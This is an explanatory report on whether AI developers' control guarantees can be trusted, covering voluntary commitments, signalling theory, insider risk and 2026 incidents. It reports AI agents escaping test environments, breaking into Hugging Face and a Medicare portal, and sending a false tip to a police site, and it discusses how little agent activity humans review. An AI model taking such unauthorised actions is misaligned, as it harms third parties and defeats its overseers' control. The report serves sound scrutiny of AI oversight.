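# Can the public rely on one AI developer's promise that it controls its AI?

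## What does a developer promise when it says its AI is under control?

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, that build large AI models and sell access to them or use them in their own products. Their systems answer questions and write software, and they increasingly work as agents, carrying out tasks through tools such as web browsers, email and databases. In a nationwide US poll from September 2026, about 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

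When a developer says its AI is under control, it is making a control guarantee, a promise that its AI systems do what the company directs and that the company can correct or stop them. Most of the people who hear this promise are third parties, meaning anyone who bears the risk of an AI system without running the company that built it. They include users, governments and the general public. Third parties can't inspect the company themselves, so they need assurance, which is justified confidence in a claim, based on evidence that they can assess or have someone assess for them.

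### What there is to control

A language model starts as a very large set of random numbers. The developer feeds it text, has it predict each next fragment, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right fragment more likely. After trillions of fragments, the model can continue almost any text fluently. The developer then trains its behaviour. People or other AI models grade its answers, or software checks whether it completed a task, and the developer adjusts the numbers again to make behaviour that scores well more common. Nobody writes this behaviour line by line, as a programmer writes an ordinary program, so the developer has to test the model to find out what it does, and tests can miss things.

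The model weights are the numbers that training produces. They are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model or retrain it to behave differently. A system prompt is a set of written instructions that the operator places before the user's messages, usually where the user can't see them. It can tell the model to be brief, avoid a topic or recommend a product. Changing the prompt takes minutes and doesn't change the weights.

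Companies divide this work in broadly similar ways. Research engineers choose the training data and the grading rules. Infrastructure and security staff run the machines that store the weights. Product teams edit system prompts and the filters around the model. Executives can direct all of these people. Any of them could be an insider, a person with authorised access who could use it against the organisation's rules or the public's interest. A good deal also happens through internal deployment, the company's use of its own models in its own work, often before the public sees them.

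### Four conditions inside one promise

"Our AI is under control" sounds like a single claim. For a third party to be safe in relying on it, four separate things have to be true:

1. **Obedience.** The AI does what the company directs, and stops or changes when the company tells it to.
2. **Authority.** The orders come from people whom the company has authorised to give them.
3. **Acceptable purpose.** Outsiders can accept what those people are using the AI for.
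4. **Duration.** Obedience, authority and acceptable purpose all survive changes of staff, leaders, owners and fortunes.

Suppose millions of people consult a company's chatbot before an election, and the chatbot follows its system prompt flawlessly. An engineer who has the password but not permission adds a line telling it to play down bad news about one candidate. The chatbot complies, although the engineer had no authority to give that instruction. If the chief executive had approved the line, the instruction would have been authorized, but voters would be no better off. If the chief executive had refused on principle, the company could still go bankrupt and be sold to a buyer who adds the line. In all three cases the chatbot follows its instructions, so nobody loses control of it, and it would get a perfect score on a test of instruction-following.

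*Who May Command?* (Nguyen, 2026) gives a harsher example, in which a dictatorship uses AI to identify dissent and censor speech. The ministries supervise the model, and it works exactly as designed. "Human control is not the same as human freedom," writes Nguyen, who heads the Boston Global Forum, a policy organisation. Nguyen sets two conditions for legitimate command. The machine must stay within a mandate that a human can revoke at once, and the human authority must itself be legitimate. Nguyen argues that nearly all present effort goes into the first condition. That seems broadly right, though Nguyen's test of legitimacy, a mandate from the people governed, fits states better than companies. The maker of accounting software, for example, doesn't need to be elected. Whether outsiders can accept the company's purposes is a looser test, and it better suits most of what AI developers do.

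Obedience also requires more than including a human in the approval chain. Nguyen points out that this person may have no real control, because they may not understand the plan, may receive more requests than anyone could examine, or may get to choose only after the important action has begun. Even an AI that would stop if told to is not under much control if nobody notices in time to tell it.

### What companies have said in public

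Few companies claim total control, which would mean that the system always does what the company directs and that the company can always stop it. Nearly all the statements on record from the second half of 2026 are weaker. Companies have said how they want future models to behave, what procedures they will adopt, or that they will let somebody check.

Microsoft has come closest to putting control at the centre. Microsoft AI released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on 14 September 2026. Microsoft intends the 37-page code to guide model development in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. The code sets behavioural boundaries only for Microsoft's in-house MAI models, according to Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*. Its main rule, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts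 AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), is that human control ranks above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must also accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it sets requirements for future models and does not describe how existing ones behave. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the code a constitution of sorts for future models in a Reuters interview, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

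In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued more bluntly that a company should treat an advanced AI model like any powerful insider who might err or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, 2026). This advice is close to the opposite of a guarantee, because it assumes that models will sometimes fail to obey.

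In an interview on 23 August, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he feared that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI while everyone else lost their say (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said. He also feared that AI could escape human control, and that fear of this could lead people to give up too much liberty for safety. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, a commentary hostile to self-regulation, recounts that a month later the labs asked governments for rules at the UN Security Council while privately designing their own standards body. By the same account, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the labs would have to create that body without the government.

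Anthropic's disclaimers are even plainer. Görgen notes that about 80 of the 261 pages in its prospectus for selling shares to the public cover risk factors. These include catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. Companies selling shares have legal reasons to list every danger they can, so the section's length proves little. But the document makes clear that the company does not promise total control.

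### The commitment of 29 September 2026

The most formal promise is the one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six companies and President Donald Trump signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, though some reports list xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instead of SpaceX. Microsoft did not sign.

Duball lists the document's four points in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company is to adopt internal controls that "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of its models (alignment is roughly how far a model's behaviour matches what people intend). It is to give the responsible staff enough power to keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. It is also to submit to outside assessment, and to have an independent board-level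 committee review reports on its controls.

Each company hires its own auditors, who may be firms or individuals. The Straits Times reported that their job is to assess whether AI systems are working as their designers intended. Their reports go to the board committee. According to Görgen, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained that this means each company's own board of directors. Görgen adds that no public authority receives the reports. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences for a company that ignores the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, spoke of consequences without saying what they would be. Ordinary law still applies, and Trump named the Justice Department and the FBI among the agencies that could pursue bad actors, but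 both could do so without the agreement.

The original commitment had no deadlines, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed some with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

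This is still more than the companies offered in 2023, when seven of them made voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's White House. Some of those commitments also called for third-party oversight, but O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The 2026 document at least specifies that the company hires the auditor and reads the result.

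The government has kept one reporting requirement. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had improperly interacted with government websites, the task force told companies that they must report security incidents and repair any harm. It warned that this process "is not optional". VandeHei and Allen (2026), who quote the statement in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, call it a striking assertion of federal authority so soon after the president had endorsed a voluntary system. The requirement covers only incidents, however, and a company can report only the ones it knows about.

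Of the four conditions, the commitment mostly addresses obedience. In the version of the election chatbot example where the chief executive approved the line, an auditor asked whether the system works as its designers intended would have to say yes. Strong internal controls might well catch the engineer who acted without permission, so the document could also help with authority if companies read "controls" broadly. None of its four points covers what the company intends, or what happens to the pledge when somebody else owns the models.

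### The case for leaving control with the developer

Somebody must be able to correct a faulty AI system. Training produces behaviour that nobody specified, so people will discover some faults only once the system is in use. A powerful model that no one could repair or withdraw would be worse than one controlled by almost any ordinary company.

The developer is also the obvious candidate to control its AI. It holds the weights, the training records, and the logs of what the model did, and it employs the staff who know the model's quirks. It can edit a system prompt within hours, restore an older version, or retrain the model. A court or ministry that ordered a correction would still need the developer's engineers to make it. Trump made roughly the same point to reporters at the White House, saying "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so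 complex.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. Some companies, including most of the large Chinese developers, release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. This partly addresses Altman's worry that too few people will control AI. But once thousands of people have copies of a faulty model, its developer can do little more than publish a better one and ask them to switch. Giving control to a government avoids that problem, but it only changes who decides what the AI is for, from company directors to government officials.

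A company can also revise an internal standard in days, while Johnson said that advances in the technology and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House report on AI. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the White House document in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain open.

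An AI system's obedience to the company that runs it also matters to people who distrust AI companies, because laws, contracts and public pressure act on the system through that company. If the company cannot control the system, those measures will not control it either.

All this supports giving the developer the means to correct its models much more strongly than it supports letting the developer alone decide whether they need correcting. An aircraft manufacturer's engineers are the right people to repair a design fault, but a regulator still decides whether the aircraft may fly. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants legal liability and regulation because the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. Governments make a similar point in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), dated 10 November, which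 says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of these risks alone.

Control also carries a risk, because whatever makes a model easier to correct makes it easier to misdirect. If the election chatbot accepts every instruction in its system prompt, its developer can correct it quickly, but the engineer with the password can misdirect it just as quickly. A model trained to refuse improper orders would stop some of this, but the developer would then be relying on the model's own judgement of what is improper, and that judgement may be what needs fixing. Nguyen faces the same problem with oversight, since human command requires logs, monitoring and the power to halt a system anywhere, all of which would also serve a tyrant very well. Nguyen argues that no single laboratory, corporation or ministry should hold all of these powers, and that outsiders should be able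 to verify and challenge whoever holds them.

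## What can an outsider conclude from the promise alone?

Until outsiders can verify how a developer controls its models, they have only the developer's word. The developer may be sincere, but to learn anything from its promise, outsiders have to ask whether a company with poor control would have said something different.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing to make it and isn't bound by it, and the listener can't check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the standard theory in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender knows something a receiver doesn't, such as how safe a product is. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. The two want somewhat different actions, and both know it.

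Some truth can still get through if the sender's and receiver's interests are close. In Crawford and Sobel's worked example, the truth is a number equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to guess it exactly, and the sender wants the guess to be too high by a fixed amount. The sender can credibly report only broad categories, because a sender whose exact messages were believed would exaggerate. If the sender wants a guess that is 0.05 too high, the messages can distinguish at most three categories, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. The highest category is also the vaguest, covering more than half of the scale. If the sender wants a guess that is 0.25 too high or more, the receiver learns nothing from the message.

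A developer would like outsiders to think its control is good whether or not it is, because that belief brings customers, investors and lenient regulators. It also suffers when its models misbehave, so its interests aren't wholly opposed to the public's. But their interests differ widely over what outsiders should believe about its control, so Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts that its reassurances will carry little information.

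A developer's admission of a problem deserves more weight than a reassurance, because few companies win customers by admitting problems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". This is such an admission, although "no lab" spreads the blame to other developers.

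Observers can also learn from actions. Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that an action can inform observers about a quality if it is more expensive for people who lack that quality than for people who have it. A ten-year warranty on a washing machine costs the maker far more if its machines break than if they last, so buyers can learn something about the machines from the warranty. An expensive advertisement costs the same either way, so buyers learn much less from it.

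Pausing work is the nearest thing to a costly signal in the recent record, because it sets a company back against its competitors. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic paused some training and some security evaluations after its agents took unauthorised actions. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some work and delayed the release of its Astra model. But both companies paused after incidents that had become public, and a careless company under the same pressure might well have done so too. The pauses are decent evidence that the companies are willing to stop work, but weaker evidence that their models behaved better afterwards.

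### How far a promise should move a listener

Bayes' rule turns this comparison into arithmetic. It is easiest to use with odds, where 80% confidence becomes odds of 4 to 1:

> odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the company is sound ÷ chance of it if the company is unsound)

In this example, the numbers are imaginary and a "sound" company is one whose control guarantee is true. An outsider starts out 80% confident that a particular company is sound, which is odds of 4 to 1. If 98% of sound companies would make the promise and 95% of unsound companies would too, the promise multiplies those odds by 0.98 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.03. The new odds are about 4.13 to 1, so the promise raises the outsider's confidence from 80% to about 80.5%.

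A check by somebody else could do better, depending on how many unsound companies it catches:

| Evidence | Sound companies that produce it | Unsound companies that produce it | Confidence if the company produces it | Confidence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making the promise | 98% | 95% | 80.5% | about 62% |
| Passing a strict check | 95% | 30% | about 93% | about 22% |
| Passing a lax check | 95% | 80% | about 83% | 50% |

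Sound companies pass the strict check and the lax check equally often, but unsound companies pass the lax check more often. An outsider who hears only that a company passed cannot tell which check it took. A company that chooses its own checker has a reason to prefer the lax check.

As the last column shows, when nearly every company makes the promise, a company's silence changes the outsider's view much more than a promise does. In practice, silence has other explanations. Microsoft, for example, had its own code, so outsiders shouldn't conclude much from its missing signature on the White House commitment.

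Repeating the promise adds almost nothing, because a company willing to make it once will be willing to make it again, whether or not the promise is sound. The promise also doesn't bring a sceptic and a believer closer to agreement. A sceptic who starts at 30% confidence rises to 30.7% on hearing it, while the strict check would raise the same person to about 58%.

### Four conditions over ten years

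So far "sound" has covered only obedience. A third party also needs the other three conditions: authority, acceptable purpose and duration. The chance that all four hold is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on.

Take some generous, and again imaginary, numbers. The AI obeys with probability 0.95. Given that, the people giving orders have the authority to do so with probability 0.97. Given both, outsiders can accept the purpose with probability 0.90. The product is about 0.83. Now suppose that if everything is in order at the start of a year, it stays in order until the end of the year with probability 0.95. Over ten years that comes to 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60. All together:

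> 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.50

An outsider who gives good marks on every question should therefore put the chance that the arrangement holds for a decade at about one half. Perfect obedience from the AI would raise that chance only to 0.52, while raising the yearly figure from 0.95 to 0.99 would bring it to about 0.75. On these numbers, the public would gain far more from safeguards against a change of owner or leader than from more work on obedience.

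Other numbers would reverse that conclusion. Someone who gives advanced AI only an even chance of obeying its developer should care about obedience first, because the product can't be higher than its lowest factor. The constant yearly figure is also a simplification. A company that has already come through two changes of leadership without trouble probably deserves a better figure than one still run by its founder. These calculations show that someone can have high confidence in each part and low confidence in the whole, and that small yearly risks add up to a large one. They don't estimate the risk at any actual company.

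### What the incidents of 2026 add

The public can use companies' records, but not their promises, to tell sound companies from unsound ones, because unsound companies should have worse records. The public got its first substantial record of this kind in 2026.

In July, OpenAI was running internal tests of how well its models could break into computer systems. While looking for answers to the test, the models got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the episode as a warning shot in which the models took dangerous actions that no human directed.

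More disclosures followed. An OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched its own records. It reported three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* and a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

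Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) then described less severe cases on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In July, for example, a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (both October 2026).

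| What happened | Who noticed first | How long disclosure took |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face from about 11 July | Hugging Face, which went public on 16 July | OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, about ten days after the break-in and two days after its own security alert |
| An OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved public and non-public data | OpenAI, which had logged the incident by 12 August after reviewing old records | 83 days until OpenAI emailed the agency, and about two weeks more until the public heard |
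| Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security tests, in four incidents | Anthropic, in reviews that it began after OpenAI's disclosure | More than seven months for an incident in January, and at least three months for one in April |
| Claude took unintended actions on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form | Anthropic | About two months in the Philadelphia case |

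In these incidents, the AI mostly failed to obey, but developers were better able to stop it. Once OpenAI's staff understood what was happening, they stopped the test runs, locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed further training. The models also had weaker safeguards than the versions customers use, so the incidents are better evidence about internal deployment than about public chatbots. The harm was limited. The Australian government said that the agent had accessed no personal information, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), and Anthropic reported minimal real-world impact from its website cases.

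More troubling, a developer may not know whether its own promise is true, whereas Crawford and Sobel's sender does know the truth. At OpenAI, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June, according to Sabin, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop. By OpenAI's own account, the significance of what the team had seen in May was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July. An executive could have sincerely promised in June that the test environment was secure and been wrong, because a sincere promise is only as reliable as the information that reaches the person making it.

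Outsiders often could not detect the breaches themselves. CyberScoop reported that two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report had not detected the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them. Australia's security agencies missed the Medicare breach, and the government set up an inquiry into why.

Outsiders do sometimes discover incidents themselves. Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found signs in September that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face as early as 13 May. OpenAI replied that its August report had disclosed the May event, though researchers thought the activity went further than the report described. The article also says that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had made them public.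 One of these involved the software repository RubyGems. Two people familiar with the matter said that employees learned of their AI's role only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found it.

A company can miss incidents even when it searches hard for them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did in one session, and it missed the January incident. Staff found the overlooked transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR, an outside evaluation group. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other incident as severe. The effort was impressive, but the reassuring result depends partly on Claude's review of its own behavior.

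Telling the people affected took even longer in the Australian case. OpenAI had already logged the Medicare breach about four weeks before it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first looked at it almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived, so the government was responsible for some of the delay. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still said that OpenAI had taken "way too long". OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and conceded that it should have handled its response better.

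The companies deserve some credit. Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the developers' own reports, and a company with something to hide would have published less. OpenAI's disclosure led directly to Anthropic's search, and Anthropic encouraged other labs to run their own searches. But Hugging Face had already gone public when OpenAI disclosed its incident, and the three other sets of incidents were discovered only because a developer decided to look.

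### How much of the agents' work people see

The incidents would matter less if people at the companies were watching their agents closely, but Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where they work, published the estimate in November 2026. Apollo uses "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research from a company's staff to its own AI agents, including the job of reviewing other agents' work.

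They derived that figure from numbers the companies volunteered. OpenAI's reporting implies that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions went to people for review. Anthropic's automated monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, or about 100,000 a week, and people read about 50 of those. The weekly total must therefore be between 50 million and 100 million transcripts, so people read about one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts and between one in a million and one in two million overall.

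Having people review only a tiny share of what coding agents do doesn't prove that a developer is neglectful, because most of that activity is dull and good automated monitors can alert people to problems. In one incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started to review it three minutes later. Stopping the run took another two and a half hours, which is a long time at the speed agents work.

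If people see only a little of what AI agents do, oversight depends on the automated monitors and on how the few human reviewers respond when a monitor flags something. The companies' claims of near-complete monitoring are limited in scope, since Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform and OpenAI's monitoring covers only most of its deployments. Outside testers have probed some of the automated monitors, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. An outsider who hears that a company monitors its agents can conclude that some monitoring exists, but learns very little about how well it works.

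### What became of the 2023 commitments

An outsider can also check the companies' record on earlier promises. Five of the six companies that signed the White House commitment in September 2026 had also signed the Biden-era voluntary commitments. Seven companies signed those first, eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies. Using the commitments' own wording, they broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. For each indicator, they looked for evidence in what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on about 76% of them. The whole team settled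 the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Meta scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple 13%. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only Anthropic had published any sign of an insider-risk programme.

These scores measure disclosure, so a zero doesn't mean a company broke its promise. Except on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof, and some have good reasons not to disclose how they guard their model weights. Other parts of the scoring were generous. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images because they produced neither, and a company could earn a point for a helpful step even if its other behaviour contradicted it. The scores don't cover 2025 or 2026.

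Sixteen companies made the same promises, but their scores for evidence of keeping them ranged from 13% to 83%. Someone who knew only that a company had signed could not have told whether it scored near the top or the bottom. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments as much as the companies. The wording was often vague, some duties made little sense for some signatories, and nobody set up a way to monitor compliance. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment and require companies to publish it, for instance in a report six months after signing.

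### Directions to a model

Some promises are addressed to the AI itself. Anthropic has published a "constitution" for Claude, which sets out the values and conduct it wants from the model. Microsoft's draft code serves a similar purpose for Microsoft's models. In *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Suzanne Nossel objects that Anthropic's document treats safety as "directions to the model, as opposed to assurances to users". Nossel sits on the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. The Board published the piece, but Nossel was writing personally.

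The objection is that if Claude gives harmful advice or refuses a reasonable question, its constitution describes how Claude should have behaved but gives the user no right to an explanation, appeal, remedy or independent review. Nossel compares this with the US Constitution, whose framers added a bill of rights because they expected even a well-meaning government to overreach. Nossel also notes that many of the precepts in Claude's constitution apply only to versions of the model under Anthropic's direct control, which leaves open what happens when a military or a foreign government runs a customised version.

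Anthropic could fairly answer that a model that behaves well protects users better than remedies do. Publishing the directions also helps outsiders a little, because they can compare Claude's behavior with what Anthropic said it wanted. Nossel credits the company for writing down its hopes when most competitors avoid doing so. But a user who sees one bad answer can't tell whether it was a rare slip or a common fault, and the document doesn't give that user anyone to ask.

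Nossel's argument also applies to people who aren't users, although the bill of rights is mainly for users. An OpenAI agent got into Services Australia's portal when the agency wasn't chatting with an OpenAI product and had accepted no terms of service. A better complaints page for customers would not have helped the agency. Anyone in that position needs the developer to owe duties to everyone, and giving directions to a model doesn't create those duties.

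### When breaking the promise is expensive

A defender of the companies could say that their promises mean more than this suggests, because a developer has something to lose if its promise turns out to be wrong. A developer that loses control of its AI may lose customers, face lawsuits, and have to explain itself to governments.

After the Hugging Face incident, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents, Sabin reported. Australia's inquiry was to examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. A company that saw this happen to a competitor would have a strong reason to check its own test environments.

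The threat works only if somebody is likely to carry it out. Suppose a company could save $100 million by skimping on safeguards, and would lose $1 billion if outsiders discovered the result. Skimping pays whenever the chance of discovery is below 10%. A bigger penalty helps, but the company can't lose more than it owns, even if the harm costs society a trillion dollars. The incidents suggest that the threat is weak mainly because discovery is unlikely. Neither Australia nor most of the organisations in Anthropic's first report had noticed anything.

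Courts and insurers also have few earlier cases to help them work out who owes what. KQED quoted a commentator who described the Hugging Face breach as the first very big example of a highly capable AI breaking out and harming a third party.

Voluntary disclosure is supposed to fill that gap, and economists have an argument for why it might. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers in 1981, that if sellers can prove how good their products are, buyers should assume the worst of any seller who stays silent. The best sellers disclose to avoid that suspicion, then the next best, until nearly everyone has. The argument holds only if buyers can verify the disclosures and know that the seller has something to disclose.

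Outsiders often can't easily verify a company's claim that it searched its records and found no AI incidents beyond those it reported. They also often can't tell whether a company that reports no incidents had none, is hiding some, or never looked. As long as they can't, the company that searches hardest gets the worst publicity, and its competitors can avoid bad publicity by not looking.

Reputation and liability give a promise weight when the promise is specific enough to break, when the harm is visible and traceable to the developer, and when the developer can pay for the harm and expects to be in business long enough to care. A break-in at a large technology platform comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, because the platform has security staff and lawyers and knows when somebody has been inside its machines.

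The election chatbot with the engineer's added line is a much harder case. Each voter gets a fluent, plausible answer and cannot compare it with the one the chatbot would have given the day before. Nobody would know there was anything to sue over, and the company's reputation would not suffer.

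## What could an employee do with the control the company holds?

The engineer who adds a line to the election chatbot's prompt is an example of insider risk, the danger of harm from an organisation's own people. Insiders are harder to stop than intruders because the company gave them access on purpose and can't work without them. Executives are also insiders, but they are a separate problem because they can change the rules.

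### Stealing, misusing and altering a model

To steal model weights, an employee needs access to the files or to the machines that run the model, and a way to move a very large amount of data out of the company. Outsiders would probably not notice the theft, because the company would still have its own copy and its products would keep working. The stolen copy might turn up months later or never. The developer's promise of control would no longer hold for that copy, because the developer could not correct it or switch it off.

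Using a model without its safeguards is much easier, because no file has to leave the company. Developers keep versions that refuse fewer requests, partly for testing, and an employee with access to one could ask it for help with a fraud or a break-in. Outsiders might notice the crime but would probably see no sign that an AI had helped.

An employee could also alter the model or its instructions. Editing a system prompt requires only permission to change one piece of text. Tampering with the training data or the weights takes more skill and wider access, but the result lasts longer and is harder to find. The worst change would be to train in a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Outsiders see an altered model's answers, so they may notice a clumsy change, but they are very unlikely to notice a subtle one.

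The company's interests protect the public from some kinds of employee misuse more than others. Model weights are among a developer's most valuable property, so it has a strong reason to guard them, but it may lose nothing if an employee slants a prompt.

### The changes to Grok's prompt

Something very similar to the election example happened on 14 May 2025 to Grok, the chatbot xAI builds into the social network X. People who asked it about baseball or the renaming of a streaming service got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that the country's white minority is the target of an extermination campaign.

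xAI gave its explanation on X the next day. At about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that the change broke its internal policies, and that whoever made it had got round the existing review process for prompts.

A similar episode had occurred in February, when users who asked Grok for its instructions found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that a former OpenAI employee now at xAI had added it without asking anyone, and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out. If xAI's accounts are right, Grok followed instructions both times from people who had no authority to give them.

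After the May episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It published the prompts almost immediately on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Outsiders cannot tell whether the extra checks exist.

If xAI had set up the monitoring team by July, the team did not prevent Grok from praising Hitler and posting antisemitic remarks on 8 July 2025. xAI blamed a change to separate code that fed instructions to the bot, and said the change had been live for 16 hours. Publishing the prompts had helped a little, because readers could see that xAI had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. But readers can't check that the running system uses only the text a company chooses to post.

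Outsiders also couldn't verify who changed the prompt in May. xAI didn't name the person or publish the records of the change. Musk, who owned the company, had promoted the same claim about South Africa, so some people suspected that the order came from above. Nobody has produced evidence that it did. The uncertainty matters because stricter review could stop an employee acting alone but would do little about an order from the owner, since the reviewers work for the owner too.

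Users caught both changes because they were crude. A subtler one could have lasted much longer.

### One conviction and one accusation

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors showed that Ding had copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account over about a year, starting in May 2022, while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. The pages described Google's AI chips and the systems that connect thousands of them, but did not include model weights.

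According to the indictment, Google found the earlier copying only at the end of 2023, after learning that Ding had presented himself at an investor conference as the head of a Chinese start-up. Google has some of the best security engineers in the world, yet by the indictment's account an employee took its secrets for about a year before anyone there noticed.

The OpenAI recording case is still an accusation. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes the complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the complaint, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room on about 30 September 2026. It was hidden in toilet paper, in a USB port behind a television. OpenAI determined that somebody had installed it about two days earlier.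 Cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to enter it or attend meetings there.

ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) adds that the room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. OpenAI then installed one, and according to the FBI it filmed Alfozan entering and checking behind the television. OpenAI dismissed him, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. Prosecutors did not say in the complaint why he might have wanted the recordings.

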